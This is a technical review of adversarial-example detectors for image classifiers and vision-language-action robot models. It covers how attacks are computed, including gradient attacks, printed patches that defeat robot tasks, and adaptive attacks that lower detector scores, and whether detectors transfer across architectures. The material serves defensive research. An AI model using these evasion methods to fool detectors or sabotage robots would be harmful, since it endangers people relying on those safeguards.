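# Adversarial-example detectors across model architectures: what transfers, and what happens to task performance

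## What is an adversarial-example detector, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network err. An adversarial-example detector is a test that runs alongside the network and flags such inputs. The first detectors were built for image classifiers. Researchers then adapted the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. In 2026, several groups built detectors for robots that act on camera images and written instructions.

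Many detectors depend on the particular network they guard, called the protected model. A detector transfers if it still works when engineers replace that network with one of a different architecture, or when attackers prepare their inputs on a network of their own. Detection alone doesn't ensure that a robot completes its task, and the robot can keep failing even when the detector correctly flags every attack.

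### Altered pixels and printed patches

In the classic attack on an image classifier, the attacker changes every pixel a little. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a maximisation. Given a classifier f and an image x with correct label c, the attacker looks for the change ζ that makes the loss L(f(x + ζ), c) as large as possible while ‖ζ‖ ≤ ε. The loss grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and ε limits the size of the change. If the largest single change is limited to 8/255, no colour value can move by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which a person would hardly notice.

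Attackers usually solve this with the network's gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the limit and takes many small steps, pulling the image back inside the limit after each one. Both methods need a network to compute the gradient on, so every adversarial example they produce comes from a particular model.

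An attacker who changes every pixel needs access to the image data on its way from the camera to the network. A patch doesn't require that access because it can be printed as a sticker and left in the scene, though it is plainly visible. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define the attacked image as (1 − p) ⊙ v + p ⊙ δ, where v is the clean image, δ is the patch, p is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The colours inside the patch can take any value. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, placed a small colourful patch in a robot's camera view and cut task success by up to 100% on simulated tasks.

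### One answer, or a sequence of actions

A classifier gives one answer per image, so we can count its errors image by image. A policy is a model that chooses actions step by step from what it observes, and each action changes the next observation. A test that includes this feedback is a closed-loop test.

Schott and colleagues point out that altering an observation does not change the world. It affects the rest of the attempt only if it changes the action the policy chooses at that step. An attack on a single camera frame may therefore not affect the outcome, or it could make the gripper close too early and knock a cup over, so that the task fails even though every later frame is clean. Researchers therefore judge a policy by its task success rate, the share of attempts it completes correctly.

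Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In the common design Xu and colleagues describe, a visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of feature vectors, a language encoder does the same for the instruction, and a large pretrained vision-language model uses both to produce an action.

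Four of these models recur in the detection literature. The paper *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open-source model of the same name with 7 billion parameters. The model takes one image and an instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot" (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025), and outputs seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA sorts each number into one of 256 bins and outputs the bins as tokens, the way a language model outputs words.

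π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and a different kind of output. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, give it two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and it returns a chunk of 50 future actions as continuous numbers. It produces them by flow matching, which here means starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. The successor, π0.5, first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for it. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, had it clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from its training data. The smallest of the four is SmolVLA, with 450 million parameters, which Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, designed to run on consumer hardware.

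These architectures differ more in their outputs than in how they encode images. OpenVLA and SmolVLA both take image features from an encoder called SigLIP, but OpenVLA adds a second encoder. OpenVLA's developers trained both encoders further on robot data, while SmolVLA's developers left theirs frozen. Some attacks target the action tokens that OpenVLA outputs. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) could not apply these attacks directly to π0, which has no such tokens.

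The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *LIBERO* to study how robots keep learning over time, and VLA researchers now use it as a general test of task success. Three of its suites have ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but must choose between two identical bowls by their location. LIBERO-Object varies the object to be moved, and LIBERO-Goal varies the goal while keeping the objects and their layout fixed. Of the other 100 tasks, 90 are short and 10 are long. The long tasks form LIBERO-Long, which many papers call LIBERO-10. The simulator scores an attempt 1 if the goal conditions hold, for instance if the bowl is on the plate, and 0 otherwise.

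Policies fail some of these tasks even when nobody attacks them. On LIBERO-Long, Shukor and colleagues list success rates of 53.7% for OpenVLA, 73% for π0 and 71% for SmolVLA. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the success rate of an attack that aims only to make the policy fail as one minus the task success rate. By that formula, OpenVLA has an attack success rate of 46.3% on LIBERO-Long without any attack.

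### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a number from each input and raises an alarm when the number exceeds a threshold. Detectors differ widely in what this number measures. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) averages the internal features of a VLA model at one layer and passes them through a linear probe, a small trained formula that estimates the probability that a patch is present. Wang, Xu and Li measure the distance in the image between the arm's position calculated from the robot's joint sensors and its position estimated from the model's visual features. The method of Zhou and colleagues scores a whole batch of inputs by comparing it with a reference set of clean images, so an alarm applies to the batch and does not identify a particular image.

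The choice of threshold affects two rates. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Horiba and colleagues set their threshold on separate data to keep the false-alarm rate below 2%.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, with these counts at two thresholds:

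| Threshold | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 10 | 70% | 1% |

Raising the threshold removes 90 false alarms but lets 200 more attacks through, so neither threshold is inherently better. The rates also apply per image, and a robot processes many images. OpenVLA handles about six per second on one graphics card, or about 360 in a one-minute task. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that means three or four false alarms per task.

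AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without requiring a threshold. Pairing every attacked image in the example with every clean one gives a million pairs, and AUROC is the share in which the attacked image has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The two rows of the table are consistent with any AUROC between 0.873 and 0.988, because they don't determine how the scores are ordered between and beyond the thresholds. A high AUROC also doesn't determine how many false alarms a given threshold will produce.

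This becomes a practical problem when a detector moves to a new model. If every score in the example rises by 0.3, the images stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change. But the old threshold of 0.8 now flags everything that used to score above 0.5, and false alarms rise from 10 to 100. A transfer result reported only as AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the old threshold is still usable.

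### Three models behind every test

A detector experiment can involve three different models, and papers do not always keep them apart. There is the model on which the researchers computed the attacks that trained the detector, the model on which they computed the attacks for the test, and the protected model, whose failures the detector is supposed to prevent. In the simplest experiment all three are the same network. (Some detectors need no training attacks. Wang, Xu and Li fit theirs on clean images only.)

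"Transfer" has three meanings, depending on which of the three change. In the table, A is the source model, which the detector was first built around, and B is a model with a different architecture.

| Type | Training attacks computed on | Test attacks computed on | Protected model | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A | B | A | the detector, unchanged and in place |
| (b) | A | B | B | the trained detector, or its core |
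| (c) | B | B | B | the method only |

In type (a), the detector stays on the protected model and the attacks come from a different model. A defender faces this when the attacker has no access to the protected model and works on a substitute. Zhou and colleagues include a test of this kind, computing attacks on one architecture and scoring them from the features of another classifier.

In type (b), someone attaches the trained detector to a new protected model, the target model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) study this for image classifiers in *GraphRectify*, for example by moving a detector from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, which has a different architecture. Their detector takes its input from the backbone, the part of a network that turns an image into internal features. A new backbone can change both the number of features and their typical values, so the old detector may receive input unlike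 anything in its training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the core of the detector frozen and train a small interface in front of it, using attacks computed on the new backbone. This still counts as type (b), despite the refitting, because the trained core is reused.

Type (c) is much weaker. Horiba and colleagues apply the same recipe to π0.5 and SmolVLA, but select the relevant feature and train the probe separately for each model. Wang, Xu and Li describe the robot and background by the mean and covariance of their features, computed with each model's own encoder. Success on both models is evidence that the recipe is sound, but not that a detector fitted to one model would work on the other, since nobody tested that.

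*FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector that computes its features from the image alone, using nothing from the protected model. Replacing the protected model doesn't change a detector of this kind, so question (b) becomes the same as question (a), which is whether the detector recognises attacks computed on the new model.

Papers claim "generalisation" for all three types. Wang, Xu and Li use the word "generalizability" for results of type (c). The word also often refers to detecting attack methods that were missing from the detector's training. *FeatureLens* reports 16 combinations in which the training and test attacks differ. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.80% on other gradient-based attacks after training on FGSM alone. Several of those attacks are repeated or refined versions of FGSM,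 which makes the result less surprising. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a detector trained on PGD is tested on four other attack methods without retraining. *NeuroTrace* (2026) is more careful than most and does not call a detector "attack-agnostic" when its training included every attack in the test. A detector can pass tests on new attack methods without ever being given an attack from a second architecture. From here on, the letters (a), (b) and (c) mark which kind of transfer between architectures a result supports.

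### When the attack transfers

Attacks can also transfer, which is separate from a detector transferring. An attack transfers if an input altered to make one model err also makes another model err. This often works best between related models. *RAID* (2025) reports attacks on seven classifiers that tell AI-generated images from real ones. These classifiers are the targets of the attacks, not adversarial-example detectors. When images altered using one classifier were tested on the other six, they succeeded mostly within the same architecture family, and every attack computed on a single classifier had a success rate of 7.5% or less on at least one of the others. In robotics, an attacker can compute a patch on a public VLA model and use it against private versions fine-tuned from that model.

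Either the attack or the detector can transfer to a new model without the other. An altered image may make the new model err without being flagged, which is the dangerous case. The detector may also flag an image that the protected model answers correctly, because the attack never worked on that architecture. A type (a) test that counts such images as detections credits the detector with stopping attacks that would have done no harm, so the detection rate is much more informative when the researchers also report how often the protected model failed.

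## Can a detector recognise attacks made on an architecture it never saw?

A detector can often recognise these attacks if they add noise-like changes across the whole image and the changes are not too small. Most of the evidence on this kind of transfer, type (a), comes from detectors that do not read the protected model's internal features. Some compute everything from the pixels, while others pass the image through a separate network that stays the same whichever model they protect. In tests of these detectors, the attack method usually affects detection much more than the architecture does.

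### A detector with three layers

Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, built one of the simplest detectors of this kind. It has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and about 5,900 parameters. For each layer they define an energy, the average absolute value of the layer's outputs:

E = (1 / chw) · Σ |Z|

Here Z is the outputs, arranged in c channels of height h and width w, and the sum runs over all of them. The aim of training is to make the energy low for clean images and high for attacked ones.

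Moitra and colleagues train one layer at a time. The first layer learns to give clean images an energy close to 0.1 and attacked images an energy close to 0.9, with the squared distance from these targets as the loss. They then freeze it and train the second layer with targets of 0.1 and 1.3, and then the third with 0.1 and 2.3. The gap widens at each layer, which helps detect weak attacks whose energies still overlap with those of clean images after the first layer. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the energies of 200 clean images, so about 5% of clean images should cause a false alarm.

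Moitra and colleagues found that this training raised the network's Lipschitz constant, a bound on how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. By contrast, defences that make a classifier robust often try to damp small differences in the input.

For the cross-architecture test they used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and three convolutional classifiers: MobileNet-v2, ResNet18 and VGG16. They trained one detector on attacks computed on each classifier, always PGD with a limit of 8/255, and tested it on attacks computed on the other two. That gives six pairs of architectures:

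| Test input | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PGD, limit 4/255 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PGD with a limit on the overall (Euclidean) size of the change | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Square | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| AutoAttack | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Carlini–Wagner uses numerical optimisation to find a small change, and Square alters randomly chosen squares using only the classifier's output scores. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically, and AutoAttack combines several methods. In a separate test, the detector trained on ResNet18 attacks scored 0.5 on FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction.

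The score changes by at most 0.04 when the architecture changes, except for PGD with the Euclidean limit, where it changes by 0.15. Changing the attack method lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.5.

### What the scores measure

These scores, which Moitra and colleagues call AUC, are probably not AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, yet the scores change when the researchers move the threshold to a different percentile, and they never exceed 0.98. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass at one threshold, would explain both facts. With 5% false alarms, a detector that catches every attack scores (1 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.975, which rounds to 0.98. If the scores are balanced accuracy, 0.74 to 0.79 means detection rates of 53% to 63%, and the 0.5 for FAB means that the detector flags attacked images no more often than clean ones.

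The drop in performance on clean images is also consistent with a 5% false-alarm rate. VGG19, the protected model in the separate test, classifies 59% of clean images correctly. With the detector in place, 56% are both classified correctly and not flagged, which is about 95% of the original 59%.

Even the apparent misses on the stronger attacks may be partly an artefact. When the researchers computed attacks on VGG19 itself, Carlini–Wagner, Square, Auto-PGD and AutoAttack each left exactly 39% of images misclassified and unflagged. Four different methods would be unlikely to evade a detector equally often. However, VGG19 misclassifies 41% of clean images, and the attack software may have left those images unaltered because the classifier already got them wrong. If so, the detector would pass 95% of them, which is 39% of the whole set. It would flag about 61% of the set, for a balanced accuracy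 of 0.78, and the listed scores run from 0.78 to 0.80. That would mean the detector caught nearly every image that the attacks had changed. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it doesn't fit every entry. For example, PGD with the Euclidean limit has a score of 0.98 but a remaining error of 19%.

This explanation doesn't work for FAB. VGG19 misclassifies 99% of the FAB images, and 92% are images that it misclassifies and the detector fails to flag.

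The random-noise result is the most informative. The detector flags Gaussian noise as readily as FGSM, even though the noise is generated without using a model. Flagging it is useful here because the noise raises VGG19's error from 41% to 77%. But the result suggests that the detector measures how noisy an image is, whatever the cause, so it could also flag a grainy photo taken in poor light.

### Why different architectures leave similar traces

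The noise result also suggests why transfer works. FGSM moves nearly every pixel up or down by the full limit ε, following the sign of the gradient. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar values, but the signs often flip from one pixel to the next, so the attack adds fine grain. Many of the signs will differ between a ResNet and a VGG network, but both attacks add grain of the same amplitude, so a detector that responds to the grain can respond to either.

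*FeatureLens* supports this explanation. Its detector describes each image by 51 numbers. Nine frequency features summarise how much of the image's variation is coarse and how much is fine, 39 features describe changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, two describe edges and texture, and one measures the distance from a reference set of normal images. A small standard classifier uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. The frequency and brightness-change features contributed most. When the detector was trained on one attack method and tested on another, its accuracy ranged from about 86% to 99.6%. However, these tests varied the attack method and were not designed to isolate the effect of architecture.

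The theory in the same paper adds less. According to one theorem, a linear classifier can separate clean from attacked inputs if the attack shifts the features by more than their natural variation, but whether attacks do that is the point in dispute. The proof also builds the dividing line from one image and its own altered copy, a pair that a defender doesn't have.

If detectors respond to grain, they should be less accurate when there is little of it. Lowering the limit on each pixel's change from 8/255 to 1/255 cuts the energy of an FGSM change, the sum of its squared pixel differences, by a factor of 64. *FeatureLens* tests detection on images altered to make vision-language models give answers they should refuse. Accuracy was 98.2% with no limit on the change, 94.8% with a limit of 64/255, and 86.8% with a limit of 16/255, which is still twice the usual limit for attacks on classifiers.

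Smooth changes should cause trouble too. Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested an earlier detector called EPS-AD, which scores images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. The protected model was a ResNet50 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained EPS-AD once on FGSM attacks computed on ResNet50 itself and once on FGSM attacks computed on ResNet101:

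| Test attack | AUROC, training attacks from ResNet50 | AUROC, training attacks from ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Square | 0.652 | 0.624 |
| DeepFool | 0.576 | 0.555 |
| Triangle Attack | 0.587 | 0.556 |
| Average of ten settings | 0.875 | 0.858 |

DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest point at which the classifier changes its answer, so its changes are small. Triangle Attack alters the image's low frequencies, which makes its changes smooth. Both attacks fooled ResNet50 almost every time, and EPS-AD did little better than chance at detecting either. Training on attacks made against the same architecture as the test attacks barely helped. Switching to a new architecture lowered detection scores by less than two points on average, while the choice of attack changed them by more than forty. Han and colleagues point out that this is an easy test, because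 the two ResNets are very similar.

### From convolutional networks to a transformer

Zhou and colleagues cover the widest architectural gap in these tests with their batch detector, USAD. They pass the incoming batch and the clean reference set through a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, and compute two statistics from the features just before the output layer.

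The first statistic compares how scattered the features are in the two sets. For each set, V is the average similarity of an image to itself minus the average similarity between different images, so it is large when the features are scattered. The statistic is the squared difference (V_clean − V_batch)². The second compares how stable the features are under noise. Computing it involves adding random noise to each image 200 times, recording how that image's features vary together, and comparing these patterns between the two sets. The reasoning is that attacks push images away from the region where clean features lie and leave them close to a decision boundary, where a little noise has a large effect.

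The detector sets its threshold by pooling the clean reference images with the incoming batch, splitting the pool at random many times and recomputing the combined statistic for each split. It flags the batch if the statistic for the original split exceeds 95% of the values from the random splits. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% per batch, as long as clean incoming images come from the same distribution as the reference images.

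To test transfer, Zhou and colleagues kept the ResNet-18 features and computed attacks on two WideResNets, which are wider relatives of ResNet, and on a Swin Transformer, which relates image regions through attention. With perturbations limited to 4/255, USAD flagged every batch of 50 attacked images for all three architectures and all five attack methods. SAMMD, an older batch test that mainly compares average features, did much worse. Its detection rate against AutoAttack fell from 99.5% for attacks computed on ResNet-18 to between 36% and 40% for the other architectures, although its rate against FGSM rose from 61% to 77% and 79% for the WideResNets. An attack computed on another architecture can therefore leave a detectable trace in the features that a test misses because it measures the wrong property of them.

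A perfect score on batches is easier to get than a perfect score on single images, and in this test every image in the batch was an attack. Zhou and colleagues also diluted the attacks with clean images, in a test where PGD ran on ResNet-18 itself with a limit of 8/255:

| Share of attacked images | Batches of 50 flagged | Batches of 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 39.6% |
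| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

When one image in 50 is attacked, USAD flags batches no more often than its permitted false-alarm rate. The paper's analysis implies that halving the attacked share requires roughly four times as much data, counting both the batch and the reference set. Small perturbations also weaken USAD. On ImageNet, with a perturbation size of 1/255 and a ResNet-50 as both the attacked model and the source of features, it flagged 21.7% of batches made up entirely of PGD images. With a vision transformer in both roles, it flagged all of them, so the network that supplies the features matters a good deal.

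A video stream naturally supplies batches of frames. On 40-frame clips from 65 attacked videos, the method detected 81.5% of attacks with no false alarms. But a robot that processes six frames a second takes about eight seconds to collect 50 frames, and a gripper can do damage in less time.

The transfer result has two further limitations. First, the results don't list how often ResNet-18 misclassified the transferred images, so some of the detected attacks may have been harmless. Second, the test responds to any change in the distribution. When Zhou and colleagues ran the two statistics separately on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the statistics flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of the batches. Stricter thresholds reduced this to 1% and still caught more than 99% of PGD batches at 4/255.

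### A second opinion from another architecture

Han and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't depend on grain. The protected model outputs a label y for the image x, and a separate network g, by default a large vision transformer, computes a confidence g_y(x) for that label. The detector's score is 1 − g_y(x), so an image is suspect when g assigns low confidence to the label. The detector can be built without any example attacks and needs only the label from the protected model.

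The detector works because attacks often fail to transfer between architectures. Attacking VGG19 also fooled ResNet34, another convolutional network, which stayed confident in the wrong label, but the transformer's confidence fell sharply. Over ten attack settings, the detector's average AUROC was 0.993 on CIFAR-10, where the protected model was VGG19, and 0.983 on ImageNet, where it was ResNet50. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.984 for DeepFool and 0.978 for Triangle Attack, the two attacks that EPS-AD could barely distinguish from clean images.

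One of the ten settings is a test of type (a), in which attacks are computed on a substitute model. Attacks from VGG13 fooled VGG19 in 89% of cases, and the detector's AUROC was 0.970. Attacks from ResNet152 fooled ResNet50 in 98% of cases, with an AUROC of 0.981. But each substitute comes from the same family as the protected model. The hard case for this detector would be an attack computed on a vision transformer that also fools the convolutional network. Such an attack might well fool both models in the same way, and the detector would then miss it because the models agree.

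A practical objection is that the transformer is the better classifier on CIFAR-10, with 98.4% accuracy against 92.2% for the VGG19 it checks. A deployer who can run the transformer on every image might use it as the classifier instead. The detector makes more sense when the deployer has to keep the protected model for other reasons.

### Pre-trained encoders and newer comparisons

Several recent detectors take their features from a large encoder pre-trained for general use. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The method freezes most of CLIP and trains a small adapter on the image side and a few prompt vectors on the text side. The researchers hope that CLIP represents natural images compactly enough for anything unnatural to stand out.

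On face images, detection works very well for attacks related to those in training, but less well for TIPIM, an attack designed for faces. A detector trained on FGSM reaches 94.5% accuracy on TIPIM but only 84.4% macro-F1. Macro-F1 gives the clean and attacked classes equal weight, so errors on the rarer class affect it more than they affect accuracy. Training on TIFGSM instead raises macro-F1 to 98.1%. The attack method again makes the difference, and the experiment doesn't vary the architecture the attacks were made on.

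Newer work often does not test attacks made on an unseen architecture. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* holds up with several vision-language models supplying its features, but this does not test a change in the model under attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold on clean images for a false-alarm rate of 2%, a more demanding standard than AUROC alone. Its three test settings cover familiar data, new datasets and new attack methods, but not a new target architecture.

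*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained detectors on attacks computed on ResNet18 and tested them on attacks against a different architecture, FourierNet. Across three attack methods, the accuracy of the paper's own detector fell from 93.5–97.5% to 87–95%. The accuracy of feature squeezing, an older method that compares a classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image, fell from 90–94.5% to 73.5–77%.

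Feature squeezing's performance dropped because it raised more false alarms. On Carlini–Wagner attacks, its detection rate hardly moved, from 90% to 91%, but its precision, the share of alarms that were real attacks, fell from 90% to 67%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, which the accuracy figures imply, the false-alarm rate must have risen from 10% to about 44%. New attacks alone can't cause this, because they don't change the scores of clean images. Either the classifier that feature squeezing uses or the threshold probably changed along with the attacks, so this part of the comparison is not a pure test of type (a).

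## Can a detector that reads a model's internals be moved to another model?

A detector that reads a model's internals can't be moved to another model without adaptation. The best-documented method needs labelled images and attacks computed on the new model, and the old model has to keep running alongside the new one. There is little evidence on this kind of transfer, type (b), for adversarial images, and most of it comes from one October 2026 study of image classifiers, whose most striking number is hard to interpret. Detectors that compare the final outputs of two models avoid much of the difficulty, because an output such as "cat" means the same thing in both.

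### Why the features don't line up

A detector of this kind receives a list of numbers from one or more layers of the protected model, and the length of that list can differ between models. The four stages of a standard ResNet18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, while the four stages of MobileNetV2 that Vashagh and Razavi-Far use have 24, 32, 96 and 1,280. A detector built for the 64 channels of ResNet18's first stage therefore can't accept the 24 channels of MobileNetV2's first stage.

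Even if two models' activation vectors have equal lengths, a detector trained on one may not work on the other. *Convergent Learning* (2015) points out that reordering the units in a layer, and the outgoing weights to match, gives an equivalent network. Training starts from random weights, so nothing makes unit 7 in one network respond to the same thing as unit 7 in another.

Suppose a detector's score is unit 1's activation minus unit 2's, and attacks raise unit 1's activation. In a copy of the network with those two units swapped, attacks lower the score. If the detector's AUROC is 1 on the original network, it is 0 on the copy. Most other reorderings would give the detector units unrelated to the attack, so its AUROC would be near 0.5.

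Trained networks differ in more than the order of their units, so engineers can't simply match the units one by one. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that the units of two trained networks match each other less well than those of two random networks, except in the narrowest networks. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) therefore treats a model's features as fixed only up to transformations such as rotations. After a rotation, a property that one network represents with a single unit may be spread over dozens of units in another.

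In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained linear probes on one language model's features and applied them unchanged to another's. The two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, have the same width and depth. The transferred probes performed at chance, even though no attacker was trying to fool them.

### How GraphRectify moves a detector

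Vashagh and Razavi-Far divide their detector into an interface, which is specific to one backbone, and a core that they hope to reuse. The interface takes the feature maps F from four stages of the classifier, from shallow to deep. It pools each map over all image positions and passes the result through a small trained projection P:

vᵢ = Pᵢ(pool(Fᵢ(x)))

Each vᵢ, called a node, has 128 numbers whatever the width of the stage it came from. The core then builds a graph that records how similar the four nodes are:

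Aᵢⱼ = (max(0, cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) + [i = j]) / (row total)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, [i = j] adds 1 when a node is compared with itself, and the division makes each row sum to 1. The core computes a new graph for each image, so an attack that changes how shallow and deep features relate will change the graph.

Next, each node takes in information from the others, in two rounds of

hᵢ ← ψ(W_self hᵢ + W_neigh Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ hⱼ)

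where hᵢ starts as vᵢ, the W are trained matrices and ψ is a nonlinear function. The core summarises the outcome in 273 numbers: a weighted average of the nodes (128), their largest value in each position (128), the entries of A (16), and a "graph energy" that is high when connected nodes disagree. A small network turns these into the probability that the image is adversarial.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far first train the interface and core together on the old classifier, using clean images and PGD attacks computed on that classifier. The training penalises wrong answers, keeps the summary of a clean image close to that of a slightly cropped or flipped copy, and pushes the summary of the attacked image away.

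To move the detector, they freeze the core and train new projections for the new backbone. They also run every image through the old backbone to get the nodes sᵢ that the core was trained on, and use them to correct the new nodes:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + 0.1 · tanh(Rᵢ([vᵢ, sᵢ]))

Rᵢ is a small trained network that takes both nodes as input. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the correction can change each component by at most 0.1. The projections end in a normalisation step that typically gives components a size of around 1, so the correction can change a node by at most roughly a tenth of its length. Only the corrected new nodes go into the core.

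### What the adaptation gains

Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved detectors from ResNet18 to ResNet34, from ResNet34 to ResNet18, and from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2. They used three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals), STL-10 (similar subjects, but fewer labelled images) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They compared five versions of the detector under four attacks, with five amounts of data for the new backbone and three random seeds. All four attacks targeted the new classifier and the detector together. Of the 2,700 results, 432 are copies, because one version reuses the detector unchanged and so doesn't depend on the amount of new data.

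The average AUROCs were:

| Move | Reused unchanged | Trained afresh | Frozen core, new projections only | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to ResNet34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| ResNet34 to ResNet18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| ResNet18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.717 | 0.850 |
| All | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.819 | 0.877 |

GraphRectify beat a newly trained detector on every seed, by 0.037 on average, and the gain was largest when moving to a different architecture family. Without the correction, the frozen core with new projections scored 0.819, which is worse than a new detector. It also scored 0.819 when Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the correction but replaced the old model's nodes with zeros, so reuse helped only when the old backbone was also running.

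The benefit could come from the reused core or simply from running a second network on the image. A fresh detector with access to both backbones would help show which, but the comparison doesn't include one. It also omits the simplest use of the old backbone, which is to keep the original detector attached and let it score the image. GraphRectify has to run both backbones anyway, so the original detector would add very little computation.

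The attack may also have been weaker against GraphRectify than against the other versions. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the old model's nodes as "detached" during both training and inference. In PyTorch, which they used, detaching a value stops gradients from passing through it. If the attack code used the same detached nodes, the attacker had no gradient through the old backbone and was optimising against only part of the detector.

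The advantage depends on how much data is available for the new backbone:

| Share of target data | Trained afresh | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| 5% | 0.850 | 0.878 |
| 10% | 0.856 | 0.903 |
| 25% | 0.854 | 0.918 |
| 100% | 0.850 | 0.918 |

With 1% of the data, training a detector from scratch works better than adapting one with GraphRectify, which is a weakness in a method meant to save data. However, the 1% runs also involved very little training. On CIFAR-10, 1% is about 420 images, enough for roughly 20 weight updates over the whole adaptation. On STL-10, it is about 90 images and five updates. On SVHN, where adaptation ran six times as long, GraphRectify did better than training from scratch even at 1%, scoring 0.903 against 0.771. The shortage of updates may therefore matter as much as the shortage of images.

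Fresh detectors hardly improved when given 100% of the data instead of 5%, which suggests that something other than the amount of data limited them. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10 they trained for five epochs of at most 20 batches each, while GraphRectify's core had already trained for ten such epochs on the old backbone, so longer training might narrow the gap on those datasets. It seems less likely to close the gap on SVHN, where fresh detectors trained for 30 epochs and still scored 0.821 with all the data, against 0.954 for GraphRectify.

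Someone who has just trained a new classifier usually has its training images, so the bottom row of the table applies to them. The 1% row applies to someone who receives a finished classifier with only a few labelled examples.

GraphRectify had an AUROC of 0.877 but classified only 70.8% of images correctly at the fixed threshold of 0.5, compared with 66.5% for a detector trained from scratch. Anyone deploying it would have to set a new threshold using clean images run through the new model.

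All these results are for convolutional networks and 32×32 images (the STL-10 images were shrunk from 96×96). Vashagh and Razavi-Far name vision transformers as an important next step. Transformers represent an image as a sequence of tokens, so the researchers would first have to decide what counts as a node.

### What an AUROC of 0.299 means

Unchanged reuse scored well below 0.5. Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the ordering of scores learned on the old model does not survive the move. That is probably right, but a score below 0.5 is weak evidence for it, because the attacks were designed to push the score down. Each attack looks for a change ξ that maximises

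L(f(x + ξ), y) − BCE(r(x + ξ), 0)

where L is the loss of the new classifier f on the correct label y, r is the detector's output, and the BCE term is small when the detector rates the image as clean. Clean images get no such treatment. A successful attack can therefore give attacked images lower scores than clean ones, and AUROC can fall below 0.5 even if the features line up perfectly.

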